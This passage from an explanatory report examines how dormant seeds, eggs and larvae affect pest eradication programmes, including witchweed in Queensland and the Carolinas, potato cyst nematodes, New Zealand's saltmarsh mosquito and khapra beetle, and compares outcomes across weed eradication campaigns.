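More recent returns appear to be smaller. In 2024, Robeson County's list of infested fields grew from 10 to 12. The only new field in the state was in Bladen County, so the two added in Robeson had probably been released earlier. Sampson County had no infested land in December 2018 and 80 acres in 2023, but some or all of that may have been new infestation.

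APHIS says that witchweed seeds can live for up to 15 years, and NCDA&CS says 20 or more. Even by the longer estimate, few if any seeds from 1956 should still be alive. Fresh seed must have kept entering the soil, either from plants that crews missed or from fields they had not yet found.

### Witchweed in Queensland

Australia's first witchweed was found in July 2013 on a sugarcane farm near Mackay, on the Queensland coast. Two years of searching found it only on eight neighbouring properties. Soil cores from one site, at Habana, indicated about one million seeds per square metre.

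In February 2015, governments and farm industries agreed on a ten-year response to red witchweed with a budget of A$5.8 million. Biosecurity Queensland's *Prevention and Control Program for Red Witchweed* (2016) describes a three-year treatment phase. About 124 hectares eventually came under quarantine, so the original budget was roughly A$47,000 per hectare. Few programmes could afford that over a large area. The Carolinas programme had spent more than US$260 million by 2022, or about US$1,500 for each hectare ever found infested, although much of that was spent when a dollar bought more.

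Witchweed seeds are so small that separating them from soil samples is slow and difficult, so Williams and colleagues buried seeds that they could find again. In July 2016 they buried 300 perforated canisters at 25 infested sites. Each canister held mesh sachets of about 100 seeds at depths of 10, 30 and 50 cm. Crews then treated the ground above the canisters like the rest of the paddock, using combinations of soybean, corn, ethylene, dazomet and herbicide. The trial therefore measured how quickly seeds died under the programme's own treatments, which an ordinary burial trial cannot do.

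By November 2020, viability had fallen from 92.5 per cent to an average of 6.5 per cent, with 3.5 per cent at a depth of 10 cm, 8.9 per cent at 30 cm and 7.2 per cent at 50 cm. Viability varied widely between sites. At one it had fallen to 8.8 per cent by 2017, while at another, on a well-drained slope, about half the seeds were still alive in 2018. At three other sites the deepest seeds died fastest, probably because heavy clay had kept them wet for long periods.

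The programme used a 100-point system, based on the American one, to decide when to release land from quarantine. A paddock earned points for every treatment and survey, with more points for those that did most to remove the weed. If anyone found a witchweed plant there, the paddock's score went back to zero. A paddock with 100 points became eligible for release.

Unlike a count of clear years, the score rises only when someone treats or surveys a paddock. But points measure work done, not seeds killed, and the same treatments left very different numbers of living seeds at different sites. Williams and colleagues warn against releasing land on the score alone. As a check, the programme kept some canisters of seeds in the ground until a paddock reached 100 points, then dug them up and tested the seeds.

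### Forecasts and results

The trial's fall from 92.5 to 6.5 per cent in four years gives an annual survival of about 0.515 in the depletion formula. Williams and colleagues calculate that the worst areas could still have had 65,000 living seeds per square metre, or 650 million per hectare. At that survival rate, the expected number would take about 31 more years to fall to one per hectare.

Williams and colleagues nevertheless thought that accelerated decline could empty the seed bank in five to eight years in total, compared with 14 or more if the seeds died naturally. They do not show a calculation, but the 14 years comes from seed survival in an earlier burial study, so they were probably estimating when the seeds in a trial would run out. Eight years is reasonable for that. At an annual survival of 0.515, fewer than one seed in 200 would still be alive after eight years, and most sachets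 of 100 would contain no live seeds. But a hectare that began with a million seeds per square metre would still hold nearly 50 million. To leave only one per hectare by the eighth year, the treatments would have had to kill more than 99 per cent of the remaining seeds in each of the last four years.

The 31-year estimate is not very reliable either. About half the seeds died within months of burial, even without dazomet. If the calculation starts after that early drop, annual survival is about 0.60 and the wait is 40 years. The wait could also be shorter, because the figure of a million seeds per square metre comes from one site, and most of the quarantined land may have started with far fewer.

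Smith and colleagues report that the seed bank had shrunk by 99.98 per cent by March 2025, nearly nine years after the canisters were buried. A constant annual survival of 0.515 would have produced a 99.7 per cent decline, so the seeds died faster than the formula predicted. Even so, a seed bank that started with a million seeds per square metre would still have 200 alive in each square metre. At the faster average rate, it would take about another 15 years to reach one living seed per hectare.

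The 99.98 per cent figure is open to doubt. It means that one seed in 5,000 survived, or one in every 50 sachets, so a few more living seeds would have changed it considerably. The canisters also came from paddocks that had reached 100 points, where treatment had presumably gone best.

Most released land probably has far fewer seeds than the calculation for the worst site suggests. At 200 living seeds per square metre, plenty of witchweed should have come up under a host crop, but surveyors had to find none in a paddock while it accumulated its 100 points.

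The programme released its first paddocks from quarantine in June 2020 and its first whole property in July 2021. By March 2025 it had released 122.2 hectares, 98 per cent of the total, and was still treating 2.2 hectares. The forecast of five to eight years was about right for the earliest paddocks but too short for the programme as a whole.

Part of the delay came from a dense infestation that surveyors found in January 2024 in a paddock next to a quarantined one. The newly found site had no earlier detections and had never been treated. All the plants were immature, and crews destroyed them immediately and began intensive treatment. Another 14 plants came up there in February and March 2025.

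### The decisions of 2025 and 2026

A National Management Group of four governments and three farm industry bodies oversees the Queensland programme. On 6 June 2025 it approved a revised plan for 2025–26, according to the Australian Department of Agriculture's *National Management Group Communiqué* (2025). The plan combined final eradication work with "Proof of Freedom" surveys to confirm that the weed has gone.

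The group met again on 16 June 2026 and agreed that eradicating witchweed from Australia "remains technically feasible and cost-beneficial", according to the Australian Department of Agriculture's *National Management Group Communiqué* (2026). The group also approved a Proof of Freedom Response Plan for 2026 to 2030, with a shared budget of A$670,518, and expects the work to finish in June 2030. Neither decision declared witchweed eradicated, but Australia could become the first country to eradicate it if the surveys find nothing more.

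The end date does not fit easily with the programme's own stopping rule. Smith and colleagues say that crews will survey each paddock periodically for ten years after its release, and that eradication requires no finds in that time. Those ten years end in June 2030 for the first paddocks, but cannot end before 2035 for the land still under treatment in March 2025. The governments will have to accept a shorter survey period for the last paddocks or find another way to pay for later surveys. Queensland has at least kept a legal basis for the work. Business Queensland's *Red witchweed prevention and control program* gives the dates of the current control programme for the Mackay area as 18 November 2026 to 17 November 2036.

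### Nineteen plants in North Carolina

Officials and scientists broadly agreed on attacking the seed bank in the witchweed programmes, but they disagreed sharply about tropical spiderwort (*Commelina benghalensis*), a weed that tolerates the common herbicide glyphosate and sets seed from flowers above and below ground.

Researchers detected *Commelina benghalensis* in 2001 at the Cherry Research Farm in Goldsboro, North Carolina, in an 81-hectare experiment that compares farming systems over decades. Leon, Creamer and colleagues (2022), in *Eradication of Commelina benghalensis in a long-term experiment*, describe what followed. They took part in the negotiations on the researchers' side, so they are not neutral.

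State regulators wanted to fumigate every infested field. Researchers at North Carolina State University objected that this would ruin the experiment, which included organic plots and land returning to natural vegetation. In 2005 the two sides agreed that crews would use methyl bromide elsewhere on the farm but not in the experiment. There, scouts searched every field in continuous ten-day cycles, dug out each plant to a depth and radius of 50 centimetres, and recorded its position by satellite. Equipment leaving the infested fields also had to be fumigated. The scouts have cost the university more than US$1 million.

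The scouts found more than 55,000 plants in 2005. In 2019 they found 19, all in one patch of less than a hectare. Leon and colleagues projected eradication by 2024.

The two sides met in 2019 to review the programme, partly because the quarantine had become a financial burden, and found they had never agreed on what counted as success. Some people had assumed that a year or two without plants would be enough. The regulators, who had the final say, wanted either fumigation or ten consecutive clear years. They felt obliged to protect neighbouring farms with the strictest methods available, and feared being blamed if they did not use them and the weed escaped.

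The researchers replied that the data did not support that view of the risk. They also argued that the weed had become less of a threat, because farmers no longer relied on glyphosate alone and other herbicides controlled it well. Fumigation would permanently alter the soil processes that the experiment was set up to study. But there was no money to continue the programme in its original form, and the researchers reluctantly agreed to fumigation on condition that the quarantine would end within three years. In spring 2020 the state fumigated two fields, which then lay fallow for two years.

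The plant counts can be used to test both sides' waiting periods. They fell from 55,000 to 19 in 14 years, so each year's count was, on average, about 57 per cent of the previous year's. At that rate, the scouts would have expected to find one plant in 2024. The projected "eradication" therefore meant that plants would be very scarce by then, but seeds might still be in the ground.

If the decline had continued steadily and the scouts had stopped after two clear years, in 2025 and 2026, the chance of at least one more plant coming up later would have been about one in three. It would have been about 7 per cent after five clear years and under 1 per cent after ten. Waiting a year or two was too short, but ten years under full quarantine was very cautious. Leon and colleagues suggest about five years of monitoring without a quarantine, which seems a reasonable compromise unless some of the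 seeds are unusually long-lived.

The regulators asked for only two or three clear years after fumigation, and Leon and colleagues object to the difference. Some difference is justified, because killing seeds makes it more likely, before any monitoring, that the weed has gone. But the dazomet results from Queensland show that a fumigant can leave a large share of the deeper seeds alive, so programmes should still monitor fumigated sites.

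Leon and colleagues also think that the two sides should have agreed at the start on what would trigger fumigation. The original plan would have taken almost 30 years, with 19 years to the last plants and ten more of clear surveys. Most of those involved said that if they had known this, they would have preferred to fumigate at the beginning and spend the money on studying how fumigation affected the experiment. Instead, they paid for 15 years of hand removal and fumigated as well.

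Nobody found spiderwort at the farm in the four years after fumigation. The state lifted the quarantine in late 2024, more than four years after the treatment rather than the three the researchers had asked for. The years without spiderwort do not show that fumigation was necessary, since by then hand removal might also have reduced the weed to a plant or two.

In late June 2025, tropical spiderwort turned up in a cotton field in Craven County, beside the Neuse River, and NCDA&CS (2025) asked farmers across the state to check their land. Goldsboro is upstream on the same river, but that alone does not show the seed came from the research farm. The weed had appeared at another site near the university in 2015, and Leon and colleagues think farmers elsewhere in the state had probably mistaken it for a similar native plant.

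## Pests with dormant eggs, cysts and larvae

Some animal pests also have a resting stage that can outlast a control programme. The eggs or larvae stay alive in soil, mud or the cracks of a building, where a search for active animals will miss them. Different events end the resting stage in different species. Potato cyst nematodes hatch mainly in response to potato roots, southern saltmarsh mosquitoes hatch when water covers their eggs, and khapra beetle larvae resume development after a change in temperature or a fresh supply of food. A search that finds nothing is much better evidence that the pest is gone if it takes place shortly after the relevant event.

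### Potato cyst nematodes

Potato cyst nematodes are tiny worms that feed on the roots of potatoes and related plants. The two species are the golden nematode and the pale cyst nematode. When a female dies, her body hardens into a cyst that holds hundreds of eggs and stays in the soil after harvest.

Palomares-Rius, Hedley and colleagues (2016), in *Gene expression changes in diapause or quiescent potato cyst nematode, Globodera pallida*, describe two stages of dormancy in the nematode's eggs. New eggs are in diapause until a period of cold ends it. They are then quiescent, and hatch when chemicals from a host's roots reach them. The chemicals make the eggshell leaky, so the sugar trehalose escapes and water gets in. The young worm then becomes active and cuts its way out. When the researchers soaked eggs in liquid from tomato roots, only about 10 per cent of the newer eggs hatched within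 a week, far fewer than among eggs kept at 4°C for more than a year. Even next to a host, some eggs stay in the cyst until a later crop.

Up to a third of potato cyst nematode eggs hatch each spring without a host, according to PCN Hub (2022), a British website about the pest, and the young worms can last several weeks in the soil. In exceptional cases, unhatched worms have stayed alive in their cysts for 40 years.

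Whitehead (1995), in *Decline of potato cyst nematodes, Globodera rostochiensis and Globodera pallida*, measured how fast the eggs disappear without potatoes. He grew barley for four years in small plots of nine soils, and egg numbers fell by 12.8 to 40.5 per cent a year. At those rates, a million eggs would take 27 to 101 years to fall to one. The decline may slow over time. In two Irish fields, numbers fell by 57 per cent in the first year without potatoes and 40 per cent in the second. *The influence of in-egg mortality and spontaneous hatching* attributes more than three-quarters of that loss to eggs that hatched without a host.

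In Northern Ireland, land infested with potato cyst nematodes had to go without potatoes for at least 15 years before officials would resample it, according to *Decline of potato cyst nematodes in Northern Ireland* (1997), a notice from the European and Mediterranean Plant Protection Organization (EPPO). If the land failed, they could resample it every five years. About half the land had returned to use by the time of the notice, but some had been under restriction for 50 years. The nematodes declined fastest in the first six years, as a seed bank does when a minority of its seeds are long-lived.

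### Western Australia and New York

Golden nematode was detected on a farm near Perth in 1986. By 1989 inspectors had found it on six properties, with about 15 hectares infested in total, and the state had quarantined and fumigated all six. Nobody found it again after 1989, but the state did not declare eradication until 13 September 2010, according to IPPC's *Eradication of Potato Cyst Nematode (PCN) from Western Australia* (2010).

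The 21 clear years alone would not have been enough evidence of eradication, because at the slowest rate of decline Whitehead measured, nearly 6 per cent of any eggs that survived the fumigation would still have been alive in 2010. The state therefore kept looking for survivors.

Inspectors tested every potato crop in the Perth area from 1989 onwards. They dug up plants with forks to examine the roots and took soil samples on a 3-metre grid, or about 1,100 samples per hectare. Between 2006 and 2010, staff also processed 2.9 tonnes of soil from around the state and searched the 27 kilograms of organic matter it yielded. The official notice gives the chance of detection as 96 to 100 per cent. This presumably applies to infestations above some minimum size, because no sampling scheme could find a single cyst so reliably.

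Finding a cyst does not show whether its eggs are alive, and an egg that never comes near a root may remain dormant. Staff therefore collected 180 kilograms of soil from the original sites and ran bioassays over two potato seasons. In a bioassay, a potato plant grows in the suspect soil and its roots make living eggs hatch. The worms feed on the plant and produce new cysts, which are much easier to find than a few old ones. *Area freedom potato cyst nematode*, from Western Australia's agriculture department, reports that the tests found no living cysts.

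The bioassays tested 180 kilograms of soil, about one part in 200,000 of the roughly 40,000 tonnes in the top 20 centimetres of the 15 hectares. The yearly crop inspections were probably better at catching an overlooked patch, because nematodes multiply on a susceptible potato crop. However, growers in the quarantine area had to plant resistant varieties, which generally make the eggs hatch but stop most of the worms from breeding. This helps to clear nematodes from the soil but also makes survivors harder to notice.

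The nematode is still present elsewhere in Australia. EPPO's *Globodera rostochiensis* lists it as under official control in south-eastern Victoria.

Researchers first identified golden nematode in the United States on Long Island in 1941, and part of New York State is still under quarantine. The regulated area has shrunk from 312,708 acres (APHIS, 2014) to 89,303 acres (APHIS, 2025), but the area the agency considers infested has fallen only from 5,985 acres to 5,945. Officials have mostly released land that was near the nematode or exposed to it.

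Differences in egg survival probably do not explain the different results, because the species is the same in both places. New York's infested area, about 2,400 hectares, is about 160 times as large as Western Australia's was. APHIS also describes its aim in New York as preventing spread, which is containment. IPPC's *Globodera rostochiensis (Golden Nematode)* (2025) still lists the nematode in the US as present, not widely distributed and under official control.

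### Three potato crops instead of three years

After officials found pale cyst nematode in Idaho in 2006, the federal government let a field leave quarantine once it had passed a "3-year biosurvey". Three years under a non-host crop such as wheat would not have counted. The Federal Register's *Amendments to the Pale Cyst Nematode Regulations* (2019) explains that staff had to plant a host crop in soil from the field, sample the soil for nematodes, and get negative results over three crop cycles.

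*Pale Cyst Nematode; Quarantine and Regulations* (Federal Register, 2009) made the rule more flexible by replacing the three-year survey with any protocol that the head of APHIS considered sufficient. The final rule (Federal Register, 2020) releases a field once officials determine that it contains no living nematodes.

Testing starts in a greenhouse because potatoes planted in an infested field would feed any surviving nematodes, while pots keep them contained. By October 2014, seven Idaho fields had passed the greenhouse stage, according to Spudman's *Idaho PCN eradication progresses* (2014). Their owners could grow potatoes again, but the fields stayed under regulation and had to be fully surveyed after each of the next three potato crops.

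A simple example shows why a few host crops can be such strong evidence. Suppose that a site is equally likely to hold one living egg or none. If there is an egg, each potato crop has a 70 per cent chance of making it hatch, and staff always notice when it does. (The 70 per cent is only for illustration, and the example ignores eggs that die in the soil.)

| Host crops without a find | Chance that a living egg would have gone unnoticed | Chance that the site is empty |
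|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% |
| 1 | 30% | 77% |
| 2 | 9% | 92% |
| 3 | 3% | 97% |

If a site may hold a single seed that never dies and has a 3 per cent chance of coming up each year, ten years without a seedling raise the chance that the site is empty to only 58 per cent. Three potato crops without a detection are much stronger evidence that a site is empty, because each crop is much more likely to reveal a survivor.

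The true figure after three crops may be lower than 97 per cent, because eggs still in diapause or out of the roots' reach could fail to hatch each time.

### The southern saltmarsh mosquito in New Zealand

The southern saltmarsh mosquito, an Australian species, bites by day and can carry the debilitating Ross River virus. New Zealand discovered it at Napier in December 1998, after residents noticed more vicious mosquitoes than usual. The Office of the Auditor-General reports that health officials believe it had been there for up to two years. It later turned up in ten other places. CSIRO Publishing's *Mosquito Eradication* puts the cost of eradicating it at NZ$70 million over ten years.

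Female saltmarsh mosquitoes lay their eggs above the waterline in salt marshes. According to Scoop's *Saltmarsh Mosquito eradicated from Mahia*, the eggs do not hatch until heavy rain or an unusually high tide wets them. Field research in New Zealand linked hatching to more than 23 millimetres of rain and tides above 1.7 metres.

Searchers look mainly for larvae, which swim in the water and are the easiest stage to detect. Scoop's *Confirmed Finding Of Southern Saltmarsh Mosquito In Kaipara Harbour* describes teams timing a search for five to nine days after high water, so that any eggs would have had time to hatch. A search of the same marsh during a dry spell could find nothing even if the marsh was full of eggs.

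The programme nevertheless measured its waiting period in years. In a report for the Ministry of Health, Frampton (2005) lists each infested area, and the standard for eradication in every one is two years without a find. At Napier, for example, the last find was in mid-2000 and eradication was declared in July 2002.

This rule nearly failed at Kaipara Harbour, which had about 2,700 infested hectares. Teams found larvae there in February 2004 and then nothing for well over a year, so the programme was due to finish in February 2006. In early November 2005 a single adult turned up, followed by several larvae at another site, and crews treated the area. In May 2006, after a series of king tides followed by rain, surveillance teams found three adults and 19 larvae, according to Scoop's *Mosquito eradication programme begins* (2006). If nobody had found the mosquitoes in late 2005, the harbour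 would have passed the two-year test about three months before the May find.

Officials called the new finds "tail enders", but they may not have come from old eggs. The notice about the original Kaipara discovery gives a maximum survival of nine months. This figure is given for larvae but almost certainly refers to eggs, since the notice describes a stage that high water activates after a dry period. Eggs from February 2004 should therefore have died by the end of that year. More likely, a few mosquitoes had been breeding unnoticed, although the eggs may last longer than officials thought, or new mosquitoes may have arrived.

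New arrivals were a serious possibility. In May 2004 the mosquito appeared in Marlborough, on the South Island, at least 330 kilometres from any earlier site. Frampton found no biologically plausible way for it to have spread there from the treated areas and did not rule out deliberate release.

Marlborough was the last place to be cleared. Aerial treatment ended there at the start of July 2009, and RNZ's *Southern saltmarsh mosquito eradicated* (2009) reported that there had been no sign of the mosquito for a year and that it would take another 12 months to be certain. The government declared the country free of it in July 2010. But the ministers' announcement, reproduced in RWNZ Newslink (2010), dates the last larvae to December 2008. If that is right, the declaration came only about 19 months after the last larvae, and the mosquito had been missing for seven months, not a year, when treatment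 ended.

The missing five months probably did not matter much. If the eggs live for about nine months, 19 months is twice as long as any should last, and it would normally include many high tides. The clear surveys would have been much weaker evidence if the marsh had stayed dry. New Zealand also used two years without a find as the standard for another saltmarsh mosquito, *Culex sitiens*. MPI's announcement of that success, *Eradication of the mosquito Culex sitiens from New Zealand*, still counted the 2010 result as the first eradication of a saltmarsh mosquito from any country.

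### Khapra beetle

The khapra beetle, which probably came from India, is a pest of stored grain. Its larvae damage more grain than they eat, and their barbed hairs can make people ill. In good conditions a population can grow more than twelvefold in a month, so a few survivors can quickly rebuild an infestation.

Some larvae can enter diapause when they are short of food, crowded, or too hot or cold, but they look the same as larvae that cannot. Stibick (2009) says in *New Pest Response Guidelines*, a manual for US officials, that a larva in diapause can live for about nine months without food and for six years with it. Its very slow metabolism makes it extremely resistant to insecticides and fumigants. It resumes development after a month or more of much lower temperatures followed by warmth. Fresh food can have the same effect, though less effectively.

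The khapra beetle's only long-lasting invasion of the United States was discovered in 1953, in stored barley in California, where the beetle may have been present since 1946. Surveys then found it in Arizona, New Mexico, Texas and northern Mexico. Over the next 13 years, crews fumigated more than 600 infested sites and inspectors made about 97,000 visits to properties. The campaign ended successfully in 1966 and cost the government $15 million, according to Harris in *Khapra Beetle, Trogoderma granarium Everts*.

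The beetle has appeared in the country several times since. EPPO's *Trogoderma granarium* lists isolated infestations in seven states between 1980 and 1983, and officials eradicated them all. Larvae left over from the first campaign are an unlikely source, because the 14-year gap before 1980 is more than twice the longest diapause in Stibick's manual. The beetle also travels easily in cargo, and several of the seven states were not part of the earlier outbreak.

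Inspectors looking for the beetle vacuum debris out of cracks, sift grain, check the seams of sacks and put traps on walls to catch crawling larvae. Light infestations are very hard to find and may take repeated inspections. Traps are unlikely to catch larvae resting deep in cracks, so an empty trap is better evidence that active larvae are absent than that dormant ones are.

The manual requires at least three inspections of the entire property after treatment, spread over a year. They must be at least 90 days apart, with the last within 30 days of the property's release. In the north-east and other cool regions, the inspections must extend through two summers and take place when the beetles are most likely to be active.

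An unfed larva cannot survive for a year, but a larva with food can live for up to six years. The one-year rule is therefore much safer in a thoroughly cleaned building. If spilled flour remains behind a wall, a larva that survived the fumigation could live for years after the inspections end.

The two-summer requirement partly makes up for this. In an unheated building, the cold of the winter between the two summers and the warmth of the following spring together end diapause, so inspectors are more likely to find active beetles in the second summer. A heated warehouse may never get cold enough for this, so two summers there would be weaker evidence.

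### Counting both years and opportunities

A programme can include both kinds of waiting in one calculation. Let s be the annual survival of dormant eggs when nothing makes them hatch, and let h be the share of living eggs that hatch at each opportunity, such as a flood or a potato crop. After t years and k opportunities, the fraction still alive and unhatched is

s^t × (1 − h)^k.

The table uses made-up values of 0.8 for s and 0.7 for h.

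| Years | Hatching opportunities | Eggs still alive and unhatched |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 64% |
| 2 | 6 | 0.05% |
| 3 | 3 | 1.4% |
| 10 | 0 | 11% |
| 19 | 0 | 1.4% |

The same share of eggs remains after three years with three opportunities to hatch as after 19 years with none. A programme may not have to wait for these opportunities, since staff can plant potatoes in a greenhouse, much as the Queensland witchweed crews planted corn. As with the corn, they must destroy whatever emerges before it can breed.

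The formula is too optimistic if some of the eggs never get an opportunity to hatch. If potato roots miss 2 per cent of the eggs in a field, even ten crops in three years would leave about 1 per cent of all the eggs alive, nearly all of them in the soil that the roots missed. Similarly, an ordinary high tide may not reach mosquito eggs at the upper edge of a marsh. A mosquito programme should therefore record which ground each flood covered, and count a clear survey as strong evidence only for the ground that was flooded.

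## How far dormancy explains which eradications succeed

In the cases so far, governments have not done consistently better against weeds with short-lived seed, as they should have if long-lived seed were the main obstacle to eradication. Queensland gave up on chromolaena, whose seeds died within seven years in a burial trial, but the Carolinas have cleared nearly all the land infested by witchweed, whose seeds can last 15 years or more. So few programmes prove little, so researchers have compared outcomes across dozens or hundreds of them, though few recorded how long the seeds lived.

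Eradication results differ most starkly between weeds and mammals. Veitch and Clout (2002), in *Turning the Tide*, a volume of conference papers, observe that the most notable successes have been against mammals on islands. They name dormant stages such as seed banks as one reason why plants and insects are harder to eradicate. At the time, New Zealand was removing Norway rats from islands of up to 11,000 hectares. But rats differ from weeds in many other ways, such as being able to walk to poisoned bait, so comparing weeds with each other is fairer.

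### Infested area in California

Rejmánek and Pitcairn (in Veitch and Clout's volume) analysed 53 infestations of 18 weed species that California's agriculture department tried to eradicate between 1972 and 2000. The department counted an infestation as eradicated after three consecutive years without a plant.

| Infested area at the start | Eradicated | Still under way | Mean hours of work if eradicated | Mean hours so far if under way |
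|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.1 ha | 13 | 2 | 63 | 174 |
| 0.1–1 ha | 3 | 4 | 180 | 277 |
| 1.1–100 ha | 5 | 9 | 1,496 | 1,577 |
| 101–1,000 ha | 3 | 10 | 1,845 | 17,194 |
| Over 1,000 ha | 0 | 4 | – | 42,751 |

Rejmánek and Pitcairn concluded that professionals can usually eradicate an infestation smaller than a hectare, and EPPO repeats this as "almost always". The figures support that only for infestations under a tenth of a hectare, where crews cleared 13 of 15. They cleared only three of the seven between a tenth of a hectare and one hectare.

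The three successes above 100 hectares are also less impressive than they look, because crews treated a net area of less than one hectare in each. The areas in the table are gross areas, meaning all the land over which the plants were scattered and which crews had to search.

Rejmánek and Pitcairn did not measure seed lifetime, but their data allow a rough check on whether it explains which eradications succeed. Crews had eradicated six infestations of Scotch thistle and were still working on seven others. They had eradicated two infestations of hydrilla, a water weed, and were still working on three. Differences in seed lifetime between species cannot explain why crews eradicated the same weed at one site and not at another, although seeds of one species can last longer at some sites than at others. Within individual species, larger infestations also took more effort.

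A larger infestation also usually has more seed, but the size of a seed bank only modestly affects how long it takes to empty. Having to search far more ground is a much bigger problem.

### Studies that recorded seed lifetime

Howell (2012), in *Progress toward Environmental Weed Eradication in New Zealand*, tested whether seed lifetime was related to eradication progress. The study covers all 111 programmes, against 43 species, that the country's Department of Conservation began between mid-1998 and mid-2004. Howell sorted the weeds into those that set no seed and those whose seed lasts less than a year, one to five years, or more than five. Howell measured progress as the share of a programme's known infestations where crews found no plants in 2007–08.

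Neither seed lifetime nor the initial infested area had a clear relationship with progress, although area did in California. The best predictor was which of the department's local offices ran the programme. Average progress was 66 per cent in the best group of offices and 0.7 per cent in the worst, though the differences between groups were not highly significant in further tests. Howell speculates that the better offices picked more winnable targets, searched more thoroughly and kept better records.

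By 2008 the department had cleared every known infestation in only four programmes and had dropped 21. Howell does not list persistent seed as the reason for dropping any of the 21. In 15 cases, staff had badly underestimated how many infestations there were. In one programme against butterfly bush, they found 131 new infestations in four years. In four other cases, staff could not stop the weed from spreading back in from neighbouring districts or from private land they could not enter. The last two programmes targeted a plant easily confused with butterfly bush and ended when the butterfly bush programmes did.

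This is not strong evidence that dormancy is harmless, however. Nearly half of the 90 surviving programmes had not cleared a single infestation. Where crews find plants at every site every year, nobody can tell whether the cause is old seed or poor searching. Howell's top class also includes both seed that lasts six years and seed that lasts sixty. *Unified system describing factors related to the eradication*, a scheme for scoring weeds, likewise uses only three classes of propagule lifetime, partly because lifetimes beyond five years are hard to determine.

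More than 97 per cent of the relapses in Howell's data came within three years of an infestation first appearing clear. But the oldest programmes had run for only ten years, so few infestations could have been clear long enough to show a late relapse.

The best evidence that seed lifetime matters comes from Australia. Dodd, Ainsworth and colleagues (2014), in *Plant Extirpation at the Site Scale*, analysed 408 attempts to clear individual sites, drawn from programmes against 17 species. They modelled how long each site took to clear, so they did not have to count unfinished sites as failures. Propagule lifetime influenced the rate of clearance, as did the size of the infestation, how often crews monitored it, how long the plant stayed detectable and how soon it could reproduce. Climate, land use and distance from the nearest manager were relatively unimportant.

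According to this finding, sites with longer-lived seed take longer to clear, but they may still be cleared eventually. The 408 sites covered only 17 species, so a few unusual weeds could have strongly influenced the estimated effect of seed lifetime.

When a weed reappears at a site, it is hard to tell whether dormancy was responsible. Holloran (2006), in *Measuring Performance of Invasive Plant Eradication Efforts in New Zealand*, used records from Raoul Island, where crews tracked seven weeds across more than 3,400 small sites. In 2003–04 they newly cleared 60 sites of Brazilian buttercup, but the weed returned to 52 others. Its long-lived seed bank could explain this, but Holloran points out that crews may have missed plants, or that two years without plants may have been too short a time to call a site clear. Requiring three years removed about a third of the relapses.

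### Access, effort and money

Two worldwide comparisons of eradication campaigns examined explanations other than dormancy. In *When are eradication campaigns successful?*, Pluess, Cannon and colleagues (2012) tested four common beliefs about what helps eradication, using 136 campaigns against plants, invertebrates and plant diseases. Small infestations were easier to eradicate, but a quick reaction, good knowledge of the pest and an island location made no significant difference. Only 18 of the campaigns were against plants, and eight of those succeeded.

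The same paper cites a 2010 review by Gardener and colleagues of 30 projects in the Galápagos to eradicate 23 plant species that were not yet widespread. Only four projects succeeded. An island location and a limited distribution were evidently not enough to ensure success, although the count does not show how much seed contributed to the failures.

Pluess, Jarošík and colleagues (2012), in *Which Factors Affect the Success or Failure of Eradication Campaigns*, expanded the data to 173 campaigns and 29 possible factors. About half the campaigns succeeded, with the best results in greenhouses and other man-made habitats. Neither dormancy nor cost was among the 29 factors. The researchers tried to collect costs but found even rough estimates for fewer than half of the campaigns, and these were more often based on opinion than on accounts.

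Both comparisons counted campaigns that were still running in December 2009 as failures. The first data set therefore listed the broomrape and chromolaena programmes as failures more than a year before anyone decided to end them. If the researchers had included seed lifetime, this rule would have exaggerated its effect, because long-lived seeds make eradication slower and the rule counts slow programmes as failures.

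*Management inputs, site conditions, and fire history shape outcomes* (Valliere, Parra and Algiers 2026) is the newest large comparison. Valliere and colleagues resurveyed 279 infestations of 17 species in the Santa Monica Mountains near Los Angeles, where park staff had worked for nearly two decades. Staff had reduced about 86 per cent of the infestations and eradicated 23 per cent. Infestations were less likely to disappear if they were large and dense, on steep slopes, or in places that burned often. The researchers did not test seed lifetime, and many of the weeds were too widespread for eradication to be a realistic aim.

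Their result on slopes doesn't necessarily contradict the Australian finding that access hardly matters, because the two studies measured different things. A site can be a short drive from the office and still be hard to search. In New Zealand, staff told Howell that the infestations they failed to visit were typically remote or hard to reach.

The evidence that more effort improves results is mixed. In the Santa Monica Mountains, more labour and more frequent treatment generally brought larger reductions. In New Zealand, progress had no clear relationship with hours spent, but it was greater where workers visited a larger share of the infestations. California's unfinished projects had taken more hours than its successful ones. Difficult infestations take more work, which probably hides some of the benefit of effort in all these records.

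### Three weeds in Western Australia

Kochia is the usual example of a weed that was easy to eradicate because its seeds die quickly. Dodd and Randall give its history in *Eradication of kochia (Bassia scoparia (L.) A.J.Scott, Chenopodiaceae) in Western Australia*. (This is Jonathan Dodd, not the Dodd cited for the 408 sites.) The plant arrived in May 1990 in a seed mix for salt-damaged farmland, and by late 1991 landholders had sown it at 68 sites. A dead kochia plant snaps off at the ground and blows away as a tumbleweed, scattering seed. Within months, two infestations of less than 10 hectares each had grown to 750 hectares. The total infested area peaked at 3,277 hectares in 1993.

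The Californian record would suggest giving up on an area that large, although most of the individual infestations were small. Yet nobody has reported a kochia plant in the state since March 2000, according to the Invasive Plants and Animals Committee (2016), an Australian government body.

Short-lived seed must have helped, since most of the seed bank is gone within 12 months. But the programme also had advantages that few others have had. The merchant's sales records showed where the seed had gone, although in 1996 thousands of plants turned up near demonstration plots that nobody had reported. Fences around many of the plots stopped the tumbleweeds, and the plants are large and usually grow for months before they flower. The Invasive Plants and Animals Committee lists limited seed dormancy as one of several things in the programme's favour, and there is no way to separate its contribution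 from the rest.

Bitou bush is a useful comparison because scientists measured its seed bank while crews removed the plants. *Long term monitoring of recruitment dynamics determines eradication feasibility* (2019) describes this work on the only known population in Western Australia. Boneseed, the other form of the same shrub, shows what can happen to a similar weed when funding is unreliable. In *Informing eradication feasibility*, Batchelor, Scott and Webber (2025) pieced together boneseed's record from the files of many land managers.

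| | Kochia | Bitou bush | Boneseed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated seed lifetime | 1–3 years | up to about 8 years | 3–9 years |
| Extent | 52 naturalised sites in 1992 | one population, 253 ha surveyed | 47 known populations in early 2020 |
| Labour | about 15,500 hours | 97 person-days in six years | no full record |
| Continuity | four years of dedicated funding, then further monitoring | annual results from 2012 to 2018 | short-term grants with gaps |
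| Outcome | last plant seen in 2000 | ten plants found in 2018 | still present |

The bitou bush crews removed 1,766 plants between 2012 and 2018. In 2018 they found only ten plants and no new seedlings. Living seed in the soil fell from 39.3 per square metre in 2013, when it was first measured, to 5.7 in 2017. If no new seed fell, about 62 per cent of the seeds survived each year, though the uncertainty in the two counts means the figure could be anywhere from 51 to 73 per cent.

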